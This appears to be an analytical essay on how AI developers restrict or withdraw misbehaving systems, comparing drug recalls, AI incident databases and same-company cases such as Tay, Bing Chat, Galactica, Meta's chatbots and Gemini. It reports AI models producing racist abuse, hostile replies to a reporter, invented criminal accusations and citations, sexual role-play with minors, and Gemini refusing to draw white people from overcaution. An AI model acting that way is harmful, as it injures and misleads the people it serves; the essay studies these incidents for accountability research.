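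The APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, the Vioxx group had 46 events involving blood clots and the placebo group had 26. The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). This was more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

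The apparent danger was greater in the earlier trial, where heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx, than in APPROVe, where clotting events were not quite twice as common. But APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, so the difference could no longer be explained by the comparison drug protecting the heart. Better evidence of harm seems to have prompted the withdrawal, even though the measured effect was smaller.

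Merck had a financial reason to favour the explanation that spared Vioxx, but the FDA, which earned nothing from the drug's sales, also settled for a change to the label. Sales alone may therefore not explain the four-year delay. We can't tell from this case how quickly Merck would have withdrawn a minor drug on the same evidence, but the withdrawal of Vioxx rules out the strongest version of the value explanation, in which a company never gives up a product worth billions.

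Pfizer's Celebrex was a best-selling drug of the same type. Nissen writes that in December 2004 Pfizer announced that a trial of Celebrex had also been stopped because of a significant increase in heart problems. Celebrex still stayed on the market. Commercial value can't easily explain why only one of the two best-sellers was withdrawn. The harm explanation fits better, because the evidence against Celebrex was more mixed.

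### From recalled goods to hosted models

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that executives have discretion over recalls and that financial pressure affects how they use it. Medical recalls are probably a better guide than car recalls. NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall a defective car if it refuses to, though the company can fight the order in court. Singh found that carmakers act early because they anticipate what the regulator will do. The FDA, by contrast, cannot order recalls of most of the products it regulates, according to BioWorld's *No mention of social media as communication in FDA voluntary recalls guidance*. AI developers also often make the first decision themselves, although the European Commission can now order a model's withdrawal. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drug companies must pass on the reports of adverse reactions they receive, which go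 into a public database, and this makes it much harder for them to claim that they didn't know about a problem.

The findings on cost apply less well to AI. Recalls in 2016 covered 50.5 million vehicles, and Singh cites a figure of almost $22.1 billion for their cost to the industry, or about $440 per vehicle. A developer can change a model on its own servers within hours, at almost no cost per user. In the model from *Before It's Too Late*, delaying a recall is unattractive partly because each extra sale adds to the eventual repair bill. A developer that delays withdrawing a hosted product adds no such cost, so it has more reason to delay than a carmaker does, unless it expects to compensate the people harmed.

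Merck had no earlier version of Vioxx to sell instead, and it usually lost a customer when a patient switched to naproxen. An AI developer that can roll back to an earlier model keeps its customers. If the earlier model doesn't have the same fault, the developer can also roll back before it understands the fault. Much of the delay in recalling severely defective cars may come from investigating the defect, so the delay could be shorter or absent for AI products that are easy to roll back.

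Hosted systems are also easier than drugs to bring back after a withdrawal. Merck would have struggled to revive Vioxx after announcing that it caused heart attacks, so it had good reason to wait for strong evidence. A developer can take a chatbot offline on a suspicion and restore it the next day if the suspicion proves wrong. All else being equal, AI products should therefore be withdrawn more often than drugs, and for less time.

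Because hosted AI models are easy to change, developers' responses to misbehaviour are also harder to count than car recalls. A carmaker has to notify the regulator and the owners when it finds a safety defect, but an AI developer can often alter a hosted model without telling anyone, so public records are likely to miss some of the fastest repairs.

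## Studies of AI incident databases

Three databases that collect cases of harm caused by AI systems are the closest equivalent to the public registers of car and drug recalls. All three depend on press reports. Researchers have used them to count how often companies restrict a system, withdraw it or deny that anything went wrong. The counts suggest that severe responses are uncommon. The researchers didn't record what the products earned, so the counts can't show whether commercial value makes severe responses less common.

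### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on the shared accident records that helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors judge the system's part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They record allegations without ruling on them, and they normally leave out service outages and errors that never got beyond testing.

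The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out AI incidents, along with hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor adds articles to an incident for only four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. If a company withdraws a product two weeks after the first reports, the record of the original incident probably won't mention the withdrawal.

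The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI and later became a public resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

The databases depend on the press, so they contain the incidents that journalists noticed. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID probably has too many cases involving prominent companies and spectacular events, and too few that happened inside private organisations.

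This selection could create a false link between value and severity. For example, developers might withdraw ten of 100 misbehaving demos and ten of 100 misbehaving flagship models. Reporters might cover all 100 flagship cases because the products are famous, but only 20 of the demo cases, including all ten withdrawals because a withdrawal makes a good story. A database built from their articles would show developers withdrawing half of the demos (10 of 20) and a tenth of the flagships (10 of 100), even though the true rate was 10 per cent for both.

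### How often developers restrict or withdraw a system

Popchanovska and colleagues combined all three databases into 9,705 entries, of which 7,027 came from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read one article per entry and listed what anyone had done in response. It found no response in 2,803 entries, and the researchers lost nine more to a formatting error. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 response types. The researchers took 23 of these types from an existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk and added nine they had found in the incidents, including restrictions, court action, compensation and denial.

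Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in 19.5 to 25.2 per cent of the classified records, depending on the database. Denial appeared in 3.3 to 4.4 per cent, and action by courts, police or regulators appeared in 33.5 to 44.6 per cent.

These shares leave out every entry with no reported response. Counting all 9,705 entries lowers the share of restrictions to between 14 and 18 per cent. Some of the excluded articles didn't describe an AI incident, but others described one that apparently drew no response. Silence belongs with denial on the lowest step of the severity scale. Popchanovska and colleagues also point out that a company's silence rarely produces an article, so the combined share of denial and silence is probably much higher than 4 per cent.

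To check the model's labels, two people independently labelled 300 records. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of annotators, counting the model as one, by dividing the number of labels both chose by the number either chose. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. The model was therefore about as consistent as a human annotator. But the model and the two people had only the names of the response types, without the definitions, so the test shows that they used the names in similar ways, not that the labels fit the definitions.

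The restriction label is also too broad to measure severity, because it covers anything from limiting one feature to shutting down a whole product. One record received it because OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT answered personal questions and added reminders to take breaks, which would count only as a patch on the severity scale. A record about ChatGPT falsely saying that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons received the label because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool. Neither of the two records about AI-written articles on the technology site CNET received the label, even though the site's owner paused the articles after they turned out to contain errors.

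Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used categories closer to the severity scale and recorded who took each action. They used GPT-4 Turbo to code 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC. On a sample of 200 that people had also coded, the model was 87 per cent accurate about the actions and 79 per cent accurate about who took them. The table shows what AI companies did. One incident can appear in several rows.

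| Action by AI companies | Share of incidents | Nearest steps on the severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement, including denials | 46.1% | Denial or statement |
| Change to the system's design | 10.3% | Patch |
| Removal of content or product recall | 9.2% | Anything from a patch to a temporary withdrawal |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 3.7% | Feature cut off or permanent withdrawal |

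Companies made statements about twelve times as often as they ended a product or feature. The cost model predicts that cheap responses will be more common than expensive ones, but the harm explanation predicts the same pattern if most incidents are minor. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on the harm and the revenue in each case.

Both studies undercount repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring usually stay in a company's internal records, while lawsuits and fines are public. If developers of valuable products rely more on unpublicized fixes, as the cost model predicts, the databases will make those developers look less responsive than they are.

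Conversely, a company may never have carried out an action that the press reported. Journalists often describe plans as if they were completed actions, and Popchanovska and colleagues labelled both the same way. A company may also reverse a decision. CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article for each entry, usually the first that the database had linked to the incident, so their labels are likely to miss such reversals. The labels will also miss a withdrawal that came after weeks of milder measures.

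### Who gets a response

In 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging reports that contained a response. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* limited the term to public, official responses from those allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found tagged responses for 48, or 5 per cent.

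Richards and colleagues judged that even among the tagged reports, 97 per cent did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many described the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, often by blaming somebody else. For example, after researchers found high error rates in an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

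Only five reports were official responses that a company issued on its own initiative. The paper gives the total number of tagged reports as 64 in one passage and 163 elsewhere. The larger figure is probably right, because five out of 163 is 3 per cent, which matches the 97 per cent that failed to meet the definition.

The low number of recorded responses mostly reflects how the editors tagged reports. In a database of similar cases, Xiao and colleagues found public statements from AI companies for 46 per cent of the incidents they studied. A missing tag in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is therefore poor evidence that a company stayed silent.

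Richards and colleagues found that the same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with responses. They concluded that having an identifiable party to hold responsible doesn't make a response more likely, and may make it less likely. The gap could also support the explanation based on commercial value, since big technology companies were involved in 68 per cent of the incidents where one organisation did both.

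The gap is too small to support either conclusion. Systems with a single developer and deployer account for 16 of the 48 incidents with responses, and a proportional share would have been about 22. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in ten. Most of the gap also comes from incidents whose developer and deployer are both unknown. These are mainly deepfakes, and their tagged responses came from victims and lawmakers because there was no known company to respond. They make up 9 per cent of all incidents but 29 per cent of those with responses. Without them, systems with a single developer and deployer account for about 50 per cent of all incidents and 47 per cent of those with responses.

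Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that harmed organisations get more substantive replies than harmed users. Their main example is Microsoft, which published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted abuse, but opened an investigation within a month when Microsoft had harmed an organisation. The severity scale would rank these responses in the opposite order, because Microsoft took Tay offline, whereas an investigation that changes nothing in the system counts only as a statement. The rankings differ because Richards and colleagues were judging how seriously a company accounts for a failure, while the scale measures how much the company restricts the system.

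The comparison rests on only seven incidents that drew responses and involved harm to users from a system with a single developer and deployer. In three of them, the company was held to account by legislators or under existing laws. In the other four, the responses were mostly slight, although one company temporarily disabled some features. This fits the economic argument that law makes developers bear more of the harm they cause, but seven cases are too few to establish it.

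Richards and colleagues found no response from a big technology company when another business had deployed its language model. Tsoy's economic model would predict this, because the deployer bears the damage. But the evidence is weak because the tags miss so many company statements.

The AIID has since changed its definition of a response. Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide, a response is any concrete action that someone takes because of an incident, including a suspension, a refund or a court order. Tags under this definition should reveal more about severity, but researchers who compare them with older tags could mistake the change of definition for a change in how companies behave.

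### Company size is a poor measure of value

Neither Popchanovska and colleagues nor Richards and colleagues recorded revenue. The closest substitute in either study is the label "Big Tech", which Richards and colleagues applied to 16 names they gathered through web searches. The list includes OpenAI and Tesla but not Anthropic, which now earns more than OpenAI.

The label describes the company rather than the product, so a more complete list wouldn't solve the problem. Tay earned nothing, but it would get the same rating as Microsoft's best-selling software. A start-up's only product would get the lowest rating, even if the company couldn't survive without it. If big technology companies responded mildly, the reason could as easily be their lawyers, political influence or large repair teams as the value of the product.

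In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) come closer to linking incidents with money. They wanted to find out whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI causes. They merged the three databases, removed duplicates, and matched the remaining 9,001 incidents to filings from 328 companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

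The researchers had company filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk in either filing. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies revised their warnings to mention the incident itself in only 1 per cent of cases.

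This supports the cost model's assumption that a developer counts harm to outsiders only when it is likely to cost the developer something. The support is indirect because a filing shows what a company tells its investors, not what its managers consider when they decide whether to withdraw a product. Allmendinger and colleagues didn't measure how severely companies responded, and they matched incidents to companies rather than to revenue from particular products. Their sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including many start-ups.

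### A study that would measure value

To test the value explanation, a researcher would need to add three facts to each incident record: how much the product earned, how serious the harm was, and whether the developer had an alternative available. The sample should include every recorded incident in which a known developer controlled access to the system, whether or not anyone reported a response. Allmendinger and colleagues have already removed duplicates and identified the provider and the deployer separately, so their data would be a good starting point.

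The researcher would then follow each case for a fixed period, say 90 days, and use later articles, release notes and service announcements to find the most severe step the developer took. This would catch late withdrawals and reversals that a single article misses. A response would count as a restriction or withdrawal if the developer cut off at least one feature or group of users.

Revenue figures should date from before the incident, because withdrawing a product reduces what it earns afterwards. Most cases would get only a low, medium or high rating for revenue, and the product's share of the company's business would be a separate entry.

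Data on the severity of harm is easier to find, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* already classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by severity. A language model produced these ratings, and nobody has yet validated them systematically, so people would need to check them. Some doubt would remain even then. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that incident reports unavoidably contain some uncertainty, including about the extent and severity of the harm. The researcher could rerun the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible grade for each disputed case.

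**Fallback** records whether a sound earlier version existed. The researcher should judge this from what was available on the day of the incident, because judging it by whether the developer rolled back would measure the response instead.

Press attention also belongs in the study, but it is hard to measure. Richards and colleagues decided against relying on the number of reports attached to each AIID incident, which ranges from one to 58, because a single prolific contributor often submits many of them. The count therefore depends partly on how long that person keeps looking. One contributor said they stopped when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

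The OECD's monitor gathers articles automatically, so its counts wouldn't depend on volunteers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor to track how coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety. A study of developers' responses would instead need to count the articles about each incident published before the developer acted, because withdrawing a system generates more coverage.

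With these entries, the researcher could estimate the probability *p* that a developer restricts or withdraws a system:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *cH* + *dF* + *eA* + *g*(*V* × *F*)

Here *V* is value (0 for low, 1 for medium, 2 for high), *H* is the grade of harm, *F* is 1 if a fallback exists and 0 if not, and *A* is press attention. The other letters are numbers the researcher estimates from the data. Under the value explanation, *b* should be negative. Under the harm explanation, *c* should be positive and *b* about zero. Under the attention explanation, only *e* should differ much from zero.

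For example, suppose that developers restrict or withdraw 40 per cent of low-value systems when there is no fallback, and that *b* is −0.69. Each step up in value then halves the odds of a severe response. For the same harm and attention, the probability falls to 25 per cent for a medium-value system and about 14 per cent for a high-value one. A *g* of +0.69 would cancel this effect wherever a fallback exists. The cost model predicts roughly this pattern.

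Serious harm and famous products both attract reporters. If harm leads to coverage and coverage leads to a withdrawal, including the attention term *A* will make harm look less important than it was. The researcher should therefore estimate the model both with and without *A*.

There may be enough cases to study restrictions but not permanent withdrawals. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten outcomes for each term in a model like this one, which has five terms and so needs at least 50. Xiao and colleagues found only 39 incidents in which an AI company had ended a product or feature. If 19.5 per cent of the AIID's 1,127 classified records involve a restriction, there are about 220 such cases, though many would not count because someone other than the developer imposed the restriction or because it was really a patch.

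Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for the bias in a sample of only incidents the press chose to cover. Court records and complaints to regulators would add some incidents the press ignored. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that these reports aren't public. A regulator could therefore run a better version of this study than any outside researcher.

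Companies also differ in ways that are hard to record, such as how cautious their managers are. To account for this, the researcher could give each company its own baseline in the model. The estimate of *b* would then come only from companies that had incidents with products of different value.

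## Comparisons of two products from the same company

A statistical model that gives each company its own baseline needs many incidents, and nobody has yet coded them. A rougher comparison needs only two incidents at the same company, one involving a product it could easily do without and one involving a product it could not. Microsoft, Meta and Google have each had both kinds of incident.

### What these comparisons hold fixed

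Comparing two incidents at the same company largely removes differences in caution, budget and legal advice. When the incidents are at different companies, those differences could explain why one withdraws a demo and the other only patches a flagship model.

Factors other than commercial value still vary in these comparisons. Microsoft's two incidents were almost seven years apart, and in that time chatbots went from curiosities to products that companies raced to sell. Google's were 20 months apart. Meta's two demos are the best match, because both were language models that the company opened to the public within about three months of each other.

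The second incident also isn't independent of the first. Managers who have been through one scandal may build better controls before the next launch, or they may panic sooner. Crisis communication theory predicts a more severe response to a second similar failure, so the order of the incidents could produce a difference that looks like an effect of commercial value.

The comparisons also cover only three companies. Even if value made no difference and each company's record were equally likely to lean either way, all three would favour the value explanation one time in eight. Only Microsoft's record clearly does. The comparisons are more useful for ruling out simple claims, because one clear exception refutes the claim that companies always withdraw a misbehaving product that earns nothing.

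The table scores seven systems. The number in the last column is the step on the severity scale.

| System | Harm | Value to the company at the time | Most severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | Offence | Low | Permanent withdrawal (7) |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft, 2023) | Offence | High, nearly all of it expected revenue | Patch (3) |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, 2022) | Offence | Low | Statement (2) |
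| Galactica (Meta, 2022) | Offence, plus potential harm from false science | Low | Permanent withdrawal of the demo (7) |
| Assistant and AI characters (Meta, 2025–26) | At least offence, with psychological injury to minors possible | High, mostly expected revenue | Feature cut off for one group of users (4) |
| Gemini's images of people (Google, 2024) | Offence | High for Gemini, low for the feature | Feature cut off (4) |
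| Gemma (Google, 2025) | Damage to reputation, alleged | Low | One route of access cut off (4) |

### Microsoft: Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Vanian reported that the company's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled Tay together, so the two incidents share a business unit as well as a company. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Tay picked up material from the people who talked to it, and some of them set out to feed it racist abuse.

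Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), two days after Tay's launch. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft took Tay down again and never brought it back, so the withdrawal counts as permanent.

Tay had no paying users, but it had a little commercial value. Microsoft had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and millions of young people there were using it every day, according to a Santa Clara University comparison of the two. Tay was partly a test of whether that success would carry over to the United States. Microsoft might have worked longer on repairing Tay if it had had bigger hopes for it.

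Microsoft had much bigger hopes for Bing Chat, which it announced on 7 February 2023. In a call with investors that day (*New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023), it said its advertising business, which included LinkedIn as well as search, had brought in nearly $18 billion over the previous 12 months. It said each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth another $2 billion. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, called search the largest software category in existence and Microsoft "a very small share player" in it.

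One point of market share is therefore worth about $5.5 million a day. In the cost model, withdrawing a product that earned that much would be better than patching it only if the developer expected further misbehaviour to cost it more than about $136 million. But Microsoft wasn't earning the extra revenue yet, and Phil Ockenden, its finance chief for search, told investors that it would arrive gradually as more people got access. Taking the product offline for ten days in February 2023 would have cost Microsoft very little in sales. The larger risk was to the launch, which came when Microsoft had a rare chance to take customers from Google.

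About a week into the trial, Microsoft reported that testers had given a thumbs up to 71 per cent of the AI-powered answers they rated. It acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft said it might add a tool for restarting a conversation. Press accounts of the behaviour were harsher. Prakash (2023) cited an exchange in which the chatbot told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that it was talking to a reporter.

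Microsoft imposed its limits on Friday 17 February, ten days after the launch. They took away little that most people used. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, and only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Many testers complained all the same, and the company relaxed the limits in stages:

| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day |
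|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft first raised the limits four days after imposing them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" and promised to bring longer chats back. Digital Trends reported the March increase to ten exchanges, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported the later increase to 20. Within six weeks, the session limit was therefore four times the original, and users could again have sessions of 15 or more questions, the kind Microsoft had blamed for the trouble. Microsoft said it was improving the model in the meantime, so the higher limits don't show that it had stopped caring about the fault.

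Microsoft's treatment of Tay and Bing Chat favours the value explanation. Both chatbots caused offence and neither is known to have caused anything worse, yet Microsoft permanently withdrew Tay, an experiment, and only patched Bing Chat, a product it had promoted to investors. The harm explanation could still account for the difference, because the lowest grade of harm is very wide. Tay posted racist abuse where anyone on Twitter could read it, while Bing Chat was rude to one tester at a time, and most people would consider Tay's behaviour worse.

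Ease of repair is a better alternative explanation. Tay learned abusive language from its attackers, so it risked getting worse every hour it stayed online, and Microsoft had no simple setting that would stop this. Bing Chat misbehaved mostly in long conversations, so Microsoft could address the problem directly by limiting their length. If this explanation is right, Microsoft would have withdrawn Tay and limited Bing Chat's conversations regardless of either product's commercial value.

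The accident on 30 March complicates this because it shows that Microsoft was still testing Tay a week after withdrawing it, so its engineers presumably hadn't concluded that it was beyond repair. They gave up later, and whether a repair is worth finishing depends on what the repaired product would earn.

### Meta: two demos with opposite outcomes

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, as a free demo for US adults on 5 August 2022. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it soon showed signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president.

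Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August in a note at the top of Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called some of the chatbot's replies painful to see but argued that researchers needed public demos to build better chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, flagging about 290 (0.11 per cent) as inappropriate.

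That rate probably understated the problem. Xu, Ju and colleagues, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later paid people to assess a larger set of conversations from the demo. The assessors judged 0.6 per cent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4 per cent in hostile ones. About 30 per cent of participants had held hostile conversations. If participants in both groups received similar numbers of replies on average, the overall rate was (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 2.4), or about 1.1 per cent. This is about ten times the rate at which users had flagged replies, though the paid assessors may have applied a stricter standard.

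Meta kept the demo running. By the time Xu and colleagues released their data, participants had agreed to share more than 353,000 conversations, five times the number Pineau had reported. Meta used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, but it responded to the scandal itself with a statement.

In November 2022, Meta presented Galactica as a language model that could summarise research papers, solve equations and write scientific text. It took the public demo down after three days. Vice reported that scientists soon found the model citing papers that didn't exist and attributing them to real authors. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that its answers were wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". The demo also returned nothing for some queries, including "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of an automated filter.

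Meta took the public demo down early on Thursday 17 November. It described this as a pause, but the demo never returned. Researchers could still get the model.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica demos earned nothing, and neither is known to have injured anyone. The simplest version of the value explanation predicts a severe response to both because neither made money. BlenderBot 3 is a clear exception. Meta kept it up through a scandal much like Tay's, although it showed with Galactica three months later how quickly it could switch a demo off.

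The demos' value to researchers does not easily explain why Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online but took Galactica down, because both demos had research uses. BlenderBot 3 was collecting conversations that Meta wanted for training. One of Galactica's developers, quoted by Willison (2023), said that the team wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model, which would have helped with later training. If research data was a reason to keep BlenderBot 3 online, it should have been at least some reason to keep Galactica online too. And if "value" includes anything a company might want from a system, almost no response could count against the value explanation.

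Public expectations probably explain more of the difference. Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica had been "absolutely a research project" and that the gap between expectations and the state of the research was too big. She said Meta had removed the demo so that people wouldn't be misled into using it. Warnings alone can't explain the difference, because both systems had them. BlenderBot 3's users had to acknowledge that it might make untrue or offensive statements, and Galactica's demo carried four disclaimers about false output. The purpose of each system may matter more. A chatbot that insults people can still be useful for research on chatbots, whereas a scientific model that invents papers fails its intended audience at its main task.

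The attention explanation also has some support here. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced the removal with a sarcastic message to critics: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access, and LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at the company over Galactica. But BlenderBot 3 also drew plenty of ridicule, so publicity alone doesn't explain why Meta treated the two demos differently. Publicity for a second failure might explain it, and Vice did remind its readers of BlenderBot 3 when it covered Galactica.

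### Meta's assistant and minors

By 2025 Meta had far more at stake in its chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in May that a billion people a month were using Meta's assistant, which is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The same apps offer AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Neither product brought in much revenue directly, but in December 2025, in most countries, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them. Advertising supplies nearly all of the company's income.

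The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who had registered as minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured, but it stopped minors' accounts from using its main assistant for sexual role-play. In August, Reuters published extracts from an internal rulebook that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

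Meta's response then became more severe in stages. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It also said teenagers would have access to only some of its AI characters. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said teenagers would lose access to all AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the assistant, and adults kept access to both the assistant and the characters.

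The most severe of these measures cut off one feature for one group of users, and Meta announced it more than five months after the Reuters report. Meta had switched Galactica off in three days over invented citations. The comparison with Galactica strongly favours the value explanation, because the potential harm in this case was much greater but the response was milder and slower. The comparison with BlenderBot 3 is evidence against the value explanation, because Meta took more away from the commercially valuable product than it had from the one with no commercial value. The harm explanation can account for the BlenderBot 3 comparison but not the Galactica one.

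Meta could also separate the people at risk from other users, which is the most plausible alternative to a commercial explanation. It already asked users for their age and had software to estimate it, so it could protect teenagers without changing the service for adults. Meta could not have kept Galactica's public demo online by restricting it to certain users, because any reader might have believed an invented paper. Legal pressure mattered too, though its effect is hard to distinguish from that of the harm itself. Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to AI companies about children's safety in August 2025, and Meta announced the January measure shortly before a trial in New Mexico over its treatment of children.

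### Google: Gemini's images and Gemma

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Later that month users found that it would draw racially diverse groups where this was historically absurd, such as in pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people. On 22 February Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

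Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to have the feature back within a couple of weeks, but it took just over six months. On 28 August 2024 Google announced that Gemini would begin drawing people again with a new image model, first for paying subscribers. The rest of Gemini hardly changed during the pause, and it still answered questions, wrote text and drew pictures of anything other than people.

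Gemma is a family of models that Google gives away for developers to run and adapt. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google about Gemma's answer to a question about whether she had been accused of rape. According to *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), the model invented an accusation by a state trooper and set it during a campaign whose year it got wrong. The links to news articles that it cited as support led to error pages or unrelated stories.

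On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building and testing AI applications. Google said people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions, and that it had never meant Gemma for consumers. Users of AI Studio have to declare that they are developers, but VentureBeat pointed out that the site is easier for beginners than Google's other developer platform. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the model still had it.

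In a second letter, Blackburn argued that the removal did nothing about the hundreds of applications already built on the model, and told Google to shut its models down until it could control them (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Google didn't shut them down, and a new version, Gemma 4, was available in AI Studio by April 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). By then developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times, according to Google's *Gemma 4*.

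Both responses reach the same step on the severity scale, although Gemini was worth far more to Google. Google was harsher with Gemini in scope and duration. It stopped all users from generating images of people for six months, while it removed Gemma from only one website, for about five months at most. This counts against the value explanation. It doesn't fit the harm explanation either, because a false accusation of rape against a named person is worse than an absurd picture. The attention explanation fits better, because Gemini's images were in the news around the world. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, also fell by more than 4 per cent on the Monday after the pause began. The fall came too late to prompt the pause, but it may have made Google slower to end it.

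Commercial value can plausibly explain Google's response to Gemini, because Google cut off a three-week-old feature and kept the rest of the product on sale. If value protects products rather than their parts, a company should be willing to sacrifice a small part to keep selling the rest. Gemma's score is weaker evidence of Google's willingness to act than it appears, because Google could not withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded.

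### The same fault in a free model and a flagship

Another comparison, also between Google products, involves more similar harms. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that several of the company's AI products invented crimes and attributed them to him. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware judge's ruling that let his lawsuit proceed, describes his allegations without deciding whether they are true.

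Starbuck says he first alerted Google on 13 December 2023, after its chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Starbuck's lawsuit lists 22 false statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after Google's legal department had received two further notices. The statements include accusations of rape and a felony shooting. Google has said that most of the claims concern errors by Bard that it addressed in 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

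By Starbuck's account, Google left its flagship chatbot available for 22 months after his first warning, though it may have made repairs in that time. But it took the free model off AI Studio soon after Blackburn's letter. Because the accusations were similar, this comparison looks like better evidence for the value explanation than the one with Gemini's images.

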